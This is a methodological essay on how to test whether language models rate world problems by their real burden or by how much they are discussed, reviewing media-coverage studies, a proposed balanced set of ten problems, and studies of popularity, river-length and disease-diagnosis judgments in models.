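Bomlitz and Brezis (2008), in *Misrepresentation of health risks by mass media*, counted American news reports from 2003 on six hazards: SARS, bioterrorism, West Nile fever, AIDS, smoking and physical inactivity. They read at least 400 reports from each search and adjusted the count for off-topic ones. Coverage and deaths correlated at −.93. SARS and bioterrorism together killed fewer than a dozen Americans but got more than 100,000 reports, far more than smoking and physical inactivity, which killed almost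 800,000 people.

In *Comparing Frequency of Online News Coverage, Worldwide Mortality and Perceived Risk*, Villar and Zamith (2011) counted a year of articles about 11 causes of death on three American news sites. They found instead that causes that killed more people worldwide tended to get more coverage, with a rank correlation of .73.

A third comparison falls in between. Isch, in *Death in the news*, matched American deaths from 14 risks between 1999 and 2020 with articles from several major publishers. The publishers ran one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Across the 14 risks, Isch found no connection between deaths and coverage. Within each risk, monthly changes in deaths accounted for only about 2 percent of the changes in coverage.

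| List | Items | Correlation of coverage with deaths |
|---|---|---|
| US health hazards, 2003 | 6 | −.93 |
| US mortality risks, 1999–2020 | 14 | None apparent |
| US causes of death on the 1978 list | 41 | .33, or .58 with logarithms |
| World causes of death, 2009–10 coverage | 11 | .73 |

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in search terms, news sources and statistics, but the choice of items probably matters most. Bomlitz and Brezis wanted to compare new hazards with chronic ones, and new hazards have usually killed few people so far. They acknowledge that this may have biased their selection. Villar and Zamith chose nine causes to represent the main ways people die, and added only two, anthrax and H1N1 influenza, because they caused few deaths but got a lot of publicity.

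The rule for choosing problems can itself create a correlation between size and coverage. Suppose 100 problems are split evenly among four groups: large and much covered, large and little covered, small and much covered, and small and little covered. Size and coverage are uncorrelated across the 100. An author who includes only problems that are large or much covered drops the 25 that are neither, and among the remaining 75 the correlation is −.50. Our World in Data used a rule of this kind when it included overdoses, homicide and terrorism because the media often cover them. The 1978 list instead left out obscure causes, which also removed the neglected ones.

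Villar and Zamith's data show that a list of problems not chosen for divergence can fail to separate the effects of coverage and burden. They asked 225 people how concerned they were about each cause of death as a threat to society, which measures judged importance more closely than an estimate of deaths would. Concern had a rank correlation of .78 with deaths and .74 with coverage. In a regression on both, the coefficients were .52 for deaths and .36 for coverage, each with a standard error of .30. Neither differs reliably from zero, so the results are consistent with concern following deaths, coverage, or both.

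### Ten problems in four groups

The researcher can do better by choosing problems from all four combinations of size and discussion. In the table below, a problem is large if it causes more than a million DALYs a year worldwide.

| Problem | Deaths a year | DALYs a year | Evidence on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large, much discussed** | | | |
| Heart disease | About 9 million | 193 million | About 2,000 articles a year in major US outlets |
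| Homicide | Over 400,000 | Over 20 million | One article per three US deaths |
| **Large, little discussed** | | | |
| Snakebite | 274,000 to 513,000 | 14 to 26 million | Presumably little, needs a count |
| Schistosomiasis | 12,857 | 1.75 million | Presumably little, needs a count |
| Soil-transmitted worms | 3,472 | 1.38 million | Presumably little, needs a count |
| **Small, much discussed** | | | |
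| Terrorism | Several thousand | A few hundred thousand | 18% of *New York Times* coverage of deaths |
| Airliner crashes | Hundreds | Tens of thousands | Presumably heavy, needs a count |
| Shark attacks | About 10 | About 500 | Presumably heavy, needs a count |
| **Small, little discussed** | | | |
| Sleeping sickness | 1,055 | 62,000 | Presumably little, needs a count |
| Guinea worm disease | Almost none | Fewer than 15 | Presumably little, needs a count |

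The figures for snakebite deaths come from a model by Ediriweera, Kasturiratne and colleagues (2026), in *Estimates of global burden of snakebite*. *Estimation and prediction on the economic burden of schistosomiasis* gives the figures for schistosomiasis, and *Global burden of soil-transmitted helminth infections, 1990–2021* gives those for soil-transmitted worms. The estimate for sleeping sickness is from *Global Epidemiology of Vector-Borne Parasitic Diseases*. Guinea worm disease had only 15 human cases in 2024, according to WHO's *Global report on neglected tropical diseases 2025*. Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025) gives terrorism's share of coverage, and Isch gives the number of shark deaths.

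The other entries are round numbers. For snakebite and the violent or accidental deaths, the DALYs are estimated at 50 lost years per death, excluding injuries. That is accurate enough here, because the problems range from fewer than 15 DALYs to 193 million. Tornadoes could replace airliner crashes, since they also kill few people in most years.

If the researcher codes each problem as discussed either a lot or a little, discussion correlates at only about .12 with the logarithm of DALYs. With an R² of .64, ten such problems would give each coefficient a standard error of about .23. The earlier section's list, in which the two correlated at .90, needed 40 problems to reach .22.

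### Checking each item

Several obvious candidates belong in a different group, or change groups depending on the measure. A neglected disease doesn't necessarily cause a large burden. WHO estimates that all neglected tropical diseases together caused 14.1 million DALYs and 119,000 deaths in 2021, about a quarter of the DALYs from malaria alone. Schistosomiasis causes about a thirtieth of malaria's burden, which is large compared with shark attacks but small compared with heart disease.

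About 643 million people had soil-transmitted worms in 2021, but only 3,472 died from them, so nearly all of the burden is disability. Terrorism kills more people than that in a typical year, so a model that takes "importance" to mean deaths could rank terrorism above worms and still be ranking by size. The researcher has to name the measure in her question or use only pairs that deaths and DALYs rank in the same order, such as snakebite and airliner crashes.

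Coverage per death is also a poor guide to the total amount of discussion. Heart disease looks neglected at one article per 323 deaths, but it causes some 680,000 American deaths a year, so it still gets about 2,000 articles. Shark attacks may get many articles per death but few in total. If they got a thousand articles a year, that would be 100 per death, while a disease with 700,000 deaths and 10,000 articles would have one per 70 deaths. The disease would still have ten times as many articles, so the discussion hypothesis would predict a higher rating for it. If the total number of articles about shark attacks turns out to be low, they belong with Guinea worm disease.

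Counting medical papers can also move an item to another group. Ediriweera and colleagues searched two databases for studies of how many people snakes bite or kill, and found 3,992 papers and book sections since 2007. Malaria is a clearer case. When Our World in Data repeated its comparison using global causes of death, it found almost no coverage of malaria in American news, but scientists and charities write about it a lot. A language model has probably read a great deal about it, so it should not be in the little-discussed group.

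Coverage also changes with time, so one year of news can misrepresent how much a problem is discussed in a model's training text, which covers several decades. Bioterrorism, whose search terms included anthrax, received heavy news coverage in 2003, but Villar and Zamith found almost no articles on it from 2009 and 2010. Guinea worm disease probably appeared in many obituaries of Jimmy Carter, who spent decades trying to eradicate it.

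The burden figures need the same scrutiny. *Schistosomiasis Interventions in Africa* repeats an estimate of 534,000 schistosomiasis deaths, more than 40 times the number in the table. WHO has counted snakebite as a neglected tropical disease since 2017, yet its total for all such diseases, 119,000 deaths, is less than half of the new lower estimate for snakebite alone. Sleeping sickness is a small problem on either figure, but countries reported only 699 cases to WHO in 2023, fewer than the estimated deaths in 2021, presumably because the estimate includes unreported cases.

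Some errors are slips. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, attribute 36 percent of the deaths in Isch's study to heart disease and 0.00008 percent to terrorism. That would be one terrorism death for every 450,000 deaths from heart disease, or about 30 terrorism deaths in 22 years, far fewer than the attacks of September 11, 2001 killed. The terrorism figure is probably a proportion printed as a percentage, which would make it a hundred times too small.

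### What each hypothesis predicts

Four of the ten problems form two nearly ideal comparisons. On a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, homicide and snakebite kill similar numbers of people, and so do airliner crashes and sleeping sickness.

| Pair | Discussion hypothesis (pure form) | Magnitude hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Snakebite or airliner crashes | Airliner crashes | Snakebite |
| Homicide or snakebite | Homicide | No clear preference |
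| Airliner crashes or sleeping sickness | Airliner crashes | No clear preference |
| Homicide or airliner crashes | No clear preference | Homicide |
| Snakebite or sleeping sickness | No clear preference | Snakebite |
| Homicide or sleeping sickness | Homicide | Homicide |

The hypotheses predict opposite choices only in the first pair, snakebite and airliner crashes. Asking about that pair alone is not enough, because different judges can give the same answer for different reasons. The three judges below all rate snakebite at 60 and airliner crashes at 50.

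| Judge | Homicide | Snakebite | Airliner crashes | Sleeping sickness | Effect of size | Effect of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both | 80 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Follows magnitude only | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Marks down publicity | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 0 | −10 |

The effect of size is the average rating of the two large problems minus that of the two small ones. The effect of discussion is the average rating of the two much-discussed problems minus that of the two little-discussed ones. The rating of snakebite minus that of airliner crashes equals the effect of size minus the effect of discussion, which is 10 for all three judges. The rating of homicide minus that of sleeping sickness equals the sum of the two effects, which is 50 for the first judge, 10 for the second and −10 for the third. With both differences, the researcher can solve for each effect.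 With discordant items alone, size and discussion correlate at −1, so no regression can separate their effects.

Comparing all four groups also shows whether the effect of coverage depends on burden. A model's ratings might accurately reflect the size of major problems but follow coverage for minor ones. Airliner crashes would then get a much higher rating than sleeping sickness, but homicide and snakebite would get similar ratings.

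Even a consistent result on so few items can occur by chance. A model that ranked three large, little-discussed problems and three small, much-discussed ones at random would put all the large ones first one time in 20, because the large ones can fill 20 different sets of positions and only one set is the top three. That ranking would seem to support the magnitude hypothesis perfectly. With five problems of each kind, it would happen one time in 252.

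### Drama, place and wealth

Schistosomiasis and intestinal worms make people ill slowly, mostly in poor rural areas where few people write in English. Airliner crashes and terrorism are sudden, kill many people at once, and get the most coverage when the victims come from rich countries. If a model rates airliner crashes above schistosomiasis, it may be responding to any of these differences rather than to the amount of text.

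Coverage also differs in tone and in the solutions it proposes. In an analysis of about 100 articles per risk, Isch found that those on sensational risks were more negative and threatening, while those on chronic illnesses were more neutral. CSSLab's *Mortality risks blog* reports that articles on terrorism were the most likely to discuss policy and articles on diabetes the least. A model might learn from such articles that terrorism is a problem for society and diabetes is a matter of diet and insulin. It could then favor terrorism when asked which world problems matter most, even if it had read equal amounts about both.

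Comparing snakebite with shark attacks helps control for drama. Both are sudden and frightening, but snakebite kills at least 27,000 times as many people, so if a model rates shark attacks higher, drama is very unlikely to be the reason. The victims still differ in wealth and nationality. To separate those factors from discussion, the researcher needs exceptions to the usual pattern of rich countries' problems getting more coverage. Examples are Ebola, which has killed mainly Africans and got heavy coverage, and chronic kidney disease, which is common in rich countries but rarely in the news. Without such exceptions, place and discussion would be almost perfectly correlated across her list.

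### Selecting on the gap selects errors

Suppose a researcher has burden figures and article counts for hundreds of problems and picks those with the largest gaps between the two. A gap can be large because the problem is neglected, but also because the burden figure is too high or the search missed many articles. The problems with the largest measured gaps therefore tend to have errors that widen the gap. With more accurate figures, their gaps would be smaller on average, an effect known as *regression to the mean*.

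Its size depends on the reliability of both measures and on how strongly they correlate:

share of the measured gap that is real = (average reliability − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Suppose the burden figures have a reliability of .80, the article counts have a reliability of .90, and the two correlate at .70. The average reliability is .85, so the difference between the standardized scores has a reliability of (.85 − .70) / (1 − .70), or .50. If a problem's measured burden is one standard deviation above average and its measured coverage is one below, its true burden is on average only .33 standard deviations above the mean and its true coverage .67 below. The true gap is therefore 1 standard deviation on average, half the measured gap.

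Error in the burden figures biases the result toward the discussion hypothesis. A model that follows true magnitude will rate the supposedly large, neglected problems lower than their burden figures imply, and the supposedly small, publicized ones higher. The researcher would wrongly attribute these differences to discussion.

The danger is smaller for a list like the one above, whose burdens differ by many factors of ten, than for a list of major diseases. With a reliability of .97 for burden and .95 for coverage, 87 percent of the variation in the measured gap is real.

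A good remedy is to choose the items with one data source and analyze the ratings with another. The second source also has errors, but they didn't influence the selection, so they should go in both directions. A researcher who picked snakebite because of the new estimate could use the older WHO range of 81,000 to 138,000 deaths, which *Trends in snakebite deaths in India from 2000 to 2019* cites. Her estimate of deaths would drop by half or more, but it would still be thousands of times the number of people killed by sharks. She could also use one archive to choose items by coverage and another to analyze them.

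One source can check the other only if their errors are independent. *Progress and challenges for the application of machine learning*, a review of work on neglected tropical diseases, uses WHO data to put soil-transmitted worms at 1.94 million DALYs and schistosomiasis at 1.63 million. These figures could be used to check the table's GBD figures of 1.38 and 1.75 million. But WHO's 2025 report is not an independent check, because it credits staff of the institute that runs the GBD with contributions to its sections on burden.

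The new snakebite estimate could not have been in the training data of a language model trained before August 2026, so the older figure may predict the model's ratings better.

### Too few items to match

Problems that are large but little discussed, or small but much discussed, are rare when size and discussion are correlated. If both follow bell curves and correlate at .70, only about 3 problems in 200 are at least half a standard deviation above average in size and half a standard deviation below average in discussion. With a cutoff of one full standard deviation, the figure is about 1 in 2,000. If the researcher also needs half of her items to be dramatic and half undramatic, and half of each to affect rich countries, she will soon run out of problems that qualify.

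Psychologists who study language have the same trouble matching words. To test whether people recognize concrete words faster than abstract ones, they need two lists that are equal in frequency, length and everything else that affects recognition. In *Making Up Materials Is a Confounded Nuisance* (1981), the psycholinguist Anne Cutler pointed out that researchers kept discovering new influences on recognition, each of which was another property to match. She asked in the subtitle whether anyone would still be able to run such experiments in 1990. Problems may be even harder to match than words, because a language has tens of thousands of words, while perhaps only a few hundred problems have usable figures for burden and coverage.

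Matching also favors unusual items. Snakebite is a useful comparison for shark attacks because it is unlike most other neglected diseases, which progress slowly and rarely make a good story. A model's results on snakebite may therefore not generalize to a disease like river blindness.

### Problems as they occur in the world

A list on which size and discussion are unrelated doesn't represent the world, where the two are correlated. The psychologist Egon Brunswik raised this objection to laboratory experiments in general in the 1940s and 1950s. He thought that psychologists who made correlated cues independent created conditions people never meet outside the laboratory. He proposed *representative design* instead, in which researchers sample situations from a person's surroundings, much as they sample people from a population.

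In his best-known study, Brunswik had a student stopped at irregular times during her day and asked to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Larger objects generally cast larger images on the eye, but the image also shrinks with distance. Her estimates closely followed the objects' real sizes. Because the sample came from ordinary life, the result showed how well she judged size in the places where she had to judge it.

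Suppose a judge ranks world problems by size but looks only at how much each one is discussed. If size and discussion follow bell curves and correlate at .70, the judge will pick the larger of two problems about 75 percent of the time. That figure drops to 50 percent on a list where size and discussion are unrelated, and to zero on a list where every pair contrasts a large neglected problem with a small famous one. The last two lists make it easier to discover that the judge relies on discussion, but they greatly overstate how often this method gives a wrong answer in practice.

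The researcher therefore needs the selected set to learn what the ratings depend on and a random sample to learn how far they can be trusted. The sample can come from a register of causes of death or another list compiled without regard to coverage. Standardized coefficients from the selected set shouldn't be generalized to problems outside it either, because they depend on how much the items the researcher chose differ in size and coverage. Adding heart disease and Guinea worm disease, for example, widens the range of burdens, which by itself tends to raise the standardized coefficient of magnitude.

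### Problems with no burden figure

Some problems have no measured magnitude, so the researcher can't put them in any of the four groups. For a neglected disease this may be temporary, as it was for tungiasis, which is caused by sand fleas. Its first burden estimate is about as large as the rough figure for terrorism above. Treating the missing figure as zero would have put tungiasis in the same group as Guinea worm disease.

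For future risks, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, there may never be a figure to check estimates against. A researcher might hope to rely on agreement among many judges instead. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) ran an unusually large test of how much models agree. In November 2026 he asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers from 1,321 AI researchers who had been asked the same question ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

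The models may agree because the risk really is about 10 percent and they inferred this from the evidence in their training text, or because they were all trained on the same published surveys and repeated a typical answer. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, and reports that 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Models with more training text in common should agree more closely whether or not that text is right.

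Differences among the models don't show whether stated risk reflects the size of the danger or how much has been written about it. Stated risk rose with price, from 7.0 percent for a typical model at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2 percent at $16. More expensive models tend to be more capable, so their estimates may be more accurate, but they may also have memorized more of what people have written about the danger. The answers of newer models were closer together, which could mean that the answers are converging on the truth or that the models' training data overlap more.

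The survey also contains only one item, so the researcher could not estimate a coefficient for size or for discussion, even with 241,000 models. She could add other future risks and use experts' estimates to measure their magnitude. But those estimates are themselves part of the discussion, and Kauk cites a forecasting tournament in which experts and skilled generalist forecasters differed by roughly a factor of ten. Because this measure of magnitude is so unreliable, discussion would tend to get the larger coefficient whichever hypothesis was true. Kauk suggests testing whether models give the same answer when developers withhold published estimates from their training. That would show whether the models depend on those estimates, but not whether 10 percent is close to the real risk.

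## Studies of language models

No study appears to have regressed language models' importance ratings on both discussion volume and burden, for older models or the frontier models of 2026. The closest studies ask models something easier to check, such as which of two people is more popular, which of two rivers is longer or which disease a patient has. A researcher could adapt the design of the study that includes rivers to importance with few changes.

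### Popularity and training text

Mozafari and colleagues compared judgments of popularity with counts of names in OLMo's training text. Their study covered 7.4 trillion tokens and two versions of the model, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.

They asked about popularity in two ways. In the first, the model gave each name a score from 0 to 1,000, and they averaged three answers. In the second, the model chose the more popular of two names, and the majority of three answers decided each pair. They converted these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every name a strength and assumes that A beats B with probability

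strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

| Rank correlation with mentions in the training text | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 1,000 | .614 | .753 |
| Choices between two names | .737 | .795 |
| Wikipedia page views | .755 | .755 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than popularity on Wikipedia, but they report only correlations with exposure. The larger model's choices correlate with exposure more strongly than page views do, while the other three sets of judgments don't. This doesn't establish their conclusion, because they don't report how the judgments correlate with page views or a regression of the judgments on both exposure and page views.

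Given the .795 and the .755, the missing correlation must lie between .20 and just under 1. If it is .60, page views have a coefficient of zero in a regression that includes exposure, which would support the conclusion. If it is .795, exposure and page views have equal coefficients of .45. If it is .90, page views have a coefficient of .70 and exposure only .27. Mozafari and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could calculate the missing correlation.

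The choice of names also inflates the .795. Among the most mentioned names alone, the average correlation is .51, ranging from .39 for artworks to .70 for places.

Exposure predicted the larger model's judgments better than the smaller one's. The larger model may depend more on how often a name appeared in its training data, or it may be better at judging popularity, which is closely correlated with exposure. The same result for importance would be easier to interpret, because a problem can be very important but rarely mentioned.

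### Which river is longer

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked about quantities that have little to do with popularity, such as the lengths of the Danube and the Nile. Their ten quantities were

- the atomic numbers of chemical elements
- the heights of buildings and of mountains
- the populations of cities and of countries
- the lengths of rivers
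- the capacities of stadiums
- the enrollments of universities
- the hotness of peppers
- people's social media followers

Most of these have exact or nearly exact values, so magnitude is much easier to measure here than it is for diseases.

For each quantity, they took up to 1,000 Wikidata items with the most-viewed pages. They paired each item once with a partner from the larger half of the set and once with a partner from the smaller half. Ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters then compared each pair 12 times, using six wordings with the items in both orders. Three wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller. In separate prompts, the models gave a number for each item, such as a river's length in kilometers.

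The models' direct comparisons often contradicted the numbers they gave, and comparing those numbers would have produced fewer mistakes. The smallest models' direct comparisons were barely better than guesses. Something other than the numbers must have influenced the comparisons, and popularity was a plausible explanation.

Popularity and size were correlated in most of the sets, as they are for world problems. The more popular of two countries was also the more populous in 68 percent of pairs, so a model that always picked the more popular country would seem to know something about populations. The corresponding figure was 61 percent for rivers and 50 percent for buildings. For chemical elements it was only 24 percent, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are the most familiar.

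To separate the two, Lehmann and colleagues recorded four yes-or-no features for every answer:

- **Popularity:** the larger item is also the more popular one.
- **Order:** the larger item comes first in the question.
- **Co-occurrence:** the larger item's name is the one more closely associated with words such as "longest" than with words such as "shortest". They measured this with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based partly on the company they keep in text.
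- **Knowledge:** the model's own numbers put the two items in the right order.

The four features have 16 possible combinations. Lehmann and colleagues balanced these by discarding answers instead of searching for unusual items. For each wording, they counted the answers with the rarest combination and drew the same number at random from each of the others. In the resulting subset, popularity points to the right answer exactly half of the time and is unrelated to the other three features.

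A single rare combination can make the subset very small. For eight of the ten models, the subset for countries contained fewer than 100 of the model's 4,400 to 4,700 answers. The loss was smaller for most other sets, and the averages over all ten quantities are fairly precise.

They measured each feature's effect with a *risk ratio*, the share of right answers when the feature is present divided by the share when it is absent. A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference.

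| Feature | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order | The strongest of the three surface cues in all models, up to almost 2 |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Co-occurrence | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Knowledge | Rises with model size, to about 1.5 in the largest models |

(For order, the ratio measures the effect of having the larger item in whichever position the model favors.)

A popularity ratio between 1.1 and 1.25 is a small effect. If a model answers 70 percent of the balanced questions correctly and its ratio is 1.2, it is right 76 percent of the time when the larger item is more popular and 64 percent of the time when it is less popular. It therefore picks the more popular item in 56 percent of all comparisons. That figure would be 50 percent for a model that ignored popularity and 100 percent for one that relied only on popularity.

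The order of the two names mattered much more. If a study of importance always named malaria before tornadoes, a model's habit of choosing the first name could be mistaken for a judgment about malaria. Most models were also less accurate when asked for the smaller item, although the difference was negligible in the largest Qwen model. Researchers should therefore ask both which problem is more important and which is less important, with the names in each order.

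Lehmann and colleagues also used logistic regression to predict a model's choice from the items' popularity and co-occurrence. For the smallest models, the regression predicted choices better than the models' own numbers did. But it includes no measure of true size, so it can't separate the effect of popularity from that of size when the more popular item is also larger. The balanced subset is better evidence that popularity affects the choices.

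### Model size

Larger models compared items more accurately, but not always because they knew more. Numerical estimates from Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B ranked the items more accurately than those from some much larger models, but the two models did worse when comparing items directly. They often chose the item favored by popularity, order or co-occurrence even when their own estimates implied the other answer.

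Lehmann and colleagues looked at the comparisons for which a model's numbers and the surface cues predicted different answers. The largest models tended to follow their numbers when the two numbers were far apart, and to follow the cues when the numbers were close together or inaccurate. For models with 32 billion parameters, the gap between the two numbers was 0.79 standard deviations larger in the comparisons where the models followed the numbers than in those where they followed the cues. For models with 1 billion parameters, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations.

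If popular items tend to be larger, it is sensible to estimate size from popularity when the numbers are poor. A language model might do the same, rating malaria by its death toll but podoconiosis, for which it may have no reliable figure, by how often the name appeared in its training data. Its ratings would then follow magnitude among well-documented problems and discussion among the rest. A regression with one coefficient for discussion would average over the two groups and would not describe either one well. The researcher could let the coefficient vary with the accuracy of the language model's burden estimates.

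The popularity effect was present at every model size, but the published ratios don't show whether it shrinks as models grow. A risk ratio depends on how accurate a model is when the feature is absent. If popularity adds 10 percentage points, the ratio is 1.2 from a baseline of 50% but 1.125 from a baseline of 80%. Lehmann and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the ratios of different models.

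### Written reasoning

Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparisons with three Qwen3 models that could write out up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering. The models' accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the share of answers that agreed with their separately stated numbers rose by nearly the same amount.

In the balanced subset, the effects of popularity, order and co-occurrence became negligible for the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion, order mattered less than before but was still decisive, and the effects of popularity and co-occurrence stayed about the same.

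The written reasoning did not always explain the answer. Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of it and found that models often seemed to choose first and then produce numbers to justify the choice. Sometimes a model skipped the reasoning, ran out of tokens, or used different numbers from those it had given when asked directly. For example, the largest Qwen model had put Mount Davis at 2,160 meters and Grand Colombier at 1,686. While reasoning about which was lower, it put them at about 1,482 and 1,547 meters and correctly chose Mount Davis, whose real height is 979 meters. This answer counts as inconsistent with the model's earlier numbers, although the model did compare two numbers to reach it.

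Reasoning may help less with questions about importance. A question about two rivers makes clear which facts are relevant, but a question about the importance of two problems doesn't specify whether deaths, DALYs, future risk or something else should count. The amount of discussion could influence which of these the model uses. For example, a model that associates terrorism with security and malaria with health might recall accurate death tolls for both and still give them little weight. The researcher could test this by asking about the same pairs in two forms, one about importance and one about DALYs. If written reasoning removed the effect of discussion only from the DALY answers, the remaining effect would come from how the model interprets importance.

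The largest models Lehmann and colleagues tested have 32 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier. The study's results suggest that current frontier models, which are more capable and usually reason before answering, rely less on popularity in factual comparisons. But nobody appears to have repeated the balanced test on those models.

### From rivers to world problems

To adapt the test to importance, a researcher would replace river length with burden and ask models which of two problems matters more. Asking each model for its burden estimates in separate prompts would help distinguish models that get the death tolls wrong from those that get them right but don't use them when comparing problems. The published popularity ratios average over comparisons in which the model's numbers were right and those in which they were wrong. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether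 the popularity effect disappears when the numbers are right.

The result would also need a different interpretation, because there may be a reason to rate the less deadly problem as more important, whereas calling the shorter river longer is a mistake. In the adapted test, a risk ratio would measure how often the model chooses the problem with the larger burden, not how often it is right.

The balanced design does not control for several other influences. Lehmann and colleagues measured popularity by page views, which poorly predict which of two well-known names appears more often in training text. They also chose the most viewed items in each category, so their results provide little evidence about obscure ones.

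The four features also record only which item is larger or more popular, not by how much. When size and popularity are correlated, the pairs in which they agree tend to differ more in size, which makes them easier to judge. Suppose both follow bell curves and agree in 61 percent of pairs, as they did for rivers. A judge who ignores popularity, knows the sizes only roughly and is right 70 percent of the time overall will be right in about 72 percent of the pairs in which the larger item is more popular and 67 percent of the others. The popularity ratio will then be 1.06, even though popularity had no effect on the judge. For countries, where size and popularity agree in 68 percent of pairs, the false ratio is 1.11, and at the correlation of .70 used earlier for world problems it would be 1.15.

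Balancing on the model's own numbers removes part of this error, because those numbers are also more often right for large differences. Some error remains, so part of the measured popularity effect may not be real.

The researcher can deal with this by using the sizes of the differences in a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a choice:

log-odds of choosing A over B = *position* + *b* × log(mentions of A / mentions of B) + *c* × log(burden of A / burden of B)

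The *position* term accounts for any tendency to choose the first name, and the logarithms are to base 10. The ratio of *b* to *c* measures how much weight the model gives to mentions relative to burden. If *b* is .5 and *c* is 1.5, for example, having ten times as many mentions affects the choice as much as having 2.2 times the burden.

As in the earlier regressions, errors in the burden figures produce a spurious coefficient for discussion, and the 780 pairs formed from 40 problems still amount to a sample of only 40 items.

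Neither balancing nor regression controls for things that nobody measured, such as whether a river runs through a rich country. Lehmann and colleagues use the *E-value* to describe how strong such a hidden factor would have to be:

E-value = risk ratio + √[risk ratio × (risk ratio − 1)]

They report E-values of about 1.1 to 1.6 for popularity and co-occurrence, but for popularity ratios of 1.1 to 1.25, the E-value formula gives about 1.4 to 1.8. A hidden factor could therefore fully explain the popularity effect if it were related to both popularity and correct answers by a risk ratio of 1.4 to 1.8. That is a weak requirement for world problems, because drama, novelty and the wealth of the victims are probably related at least that strongly to coverage, and perhaps to judged importance as well.

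### Diseases in text and in patients

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of models' answers with both training text and health statistics. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases occur near words for racial, ethnic and gender groups in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text. They then measured the probability various models assigned to sentences stating that patients with a disease usually belong to a particular group. They ranked the groups for each disease by these probabilities and compared this ranking with the ranking by mentions and, for 15 diseases, with prevalence in the United States.

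White people were the group most often mentioned with 87 of the 89 diseases, while Indigenous people often had the highest real rates. The rankings of groups by the Pythia and Mamba models, which were trained only on the Pile, had almost no correlation with real prevalence at any model size. They usually correlated more strongly with mentions, especially for gender. But mentions were still a poor predictor, since the top-ranked racial or ethnic group in the models generally differed from the one in the text.

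These results concern which people get a disease, so they don't show whether a model ranks heart disease as more common than sleeping sickness. Each ranking has only a few groups, and Chen and colleagues compared the models' rankings with mentions and with prevalence separately instead of in one regression. Their counts also can't distinguish "white" as a description of patients from "white" in "white blood cells".

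*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) later found a stronger link with training text when it tested models on the meanings of clinical abbreviations. Accuracy correlated at .56 to .72 with estimates of how often an abbreviation and its meaning occur together in training text. Abbreviations that are common in that text are not always common in hospital notes. Larger models were fairly accurate even on meanings with few examples, so scarce text may matter less for the largest models.

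Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tried to separate how common a disease is from how much text describes it. They gave models the symptoms of patients with rare diseases and asked for a diagnosis. Eight small models ranked the correct disease first for about 40 percent of patients whose disease affects at least 1 person in 100,000, but for at most 4.6 percent of those with a rarer disease.

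Much of that difference came from a few famous diseases. One of them, neurofibromatosis type 1, accounts for 405 of the 1,167 patients in the more common group. Accuracy fell by a factor of 9 to 25 when every patient counted equally, but only 2 to 6 when every disease did. A study of world problems could go wrong in the same way if most of its questions were about malaria.

Jiang and colleagues couldn't measure how often each disease appeared in the models' training text, so they used the number of patient records for it in their collection as a substitute. This number partly reflects how much doctors have published about the disease. When they compared common and rare diseases with equal numbers of records, 95 percent of the difference in accuracy remained. When they used a second method, which matched 13 pairs of diseases, the difference was 107 percent of its original size.

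This seems to favor an effect of prevalence over one of exposure, but the number of records may be a poor measure of what the models read. If so, some of the effect of exposure would still look like an effect of prevalence after controlling for the number of records. Jiang and colleagues therefore claim only that their result limits how much exposure could explain. They also cite a 2026 study by Chen and others, separate from *Cross-Care*, with nearly the opposite result. It found no decline in accuracy with rarity and attributed the differences among diseases to how often medical papers mention them. The patients in that study came from published case reports, so even its rare diseases had been written about. Jiang and colleagues conclude that neither study isolates the effect of prevalence.

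They also tested a much larger model, the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It correctly diagnosed 18.6 percent of the patients with the rarest diseases, and 22.4 percent when it reasoned in writing. Among patients for whom it gave an answer both ways, reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points. Size therefore helped a great deal with obscure diseases, while written reasoning helped only a little. In the larger Qwen models, by contrast, reasoning had almost eliminated the popularity effect. One possible explanation is that reasoning only helps a model use facts it has already learned. Jiang and colleagues are cautious about such an explanation, because the symptoms in the prompt were often enough for a simple matching program to find the disease.

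### Discussion relative to the question

These studies assign each item a single amount of exposure, but a model may draw on different parts of its training text for different questions. An informal test in May 2026 illustrates this. Ten configurations of seven leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3, were asked two questions: where they would give money if they had some to give away, and which jobs are morally best.

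| | Where to give money | Morally best jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Global health ranked first | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Global health not mentioned | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Risks from AI ranked first or tied for first | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Risks from AI not mentioned | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Where an answer had no explicit ranking, the table uses the order in which it listed the causes.

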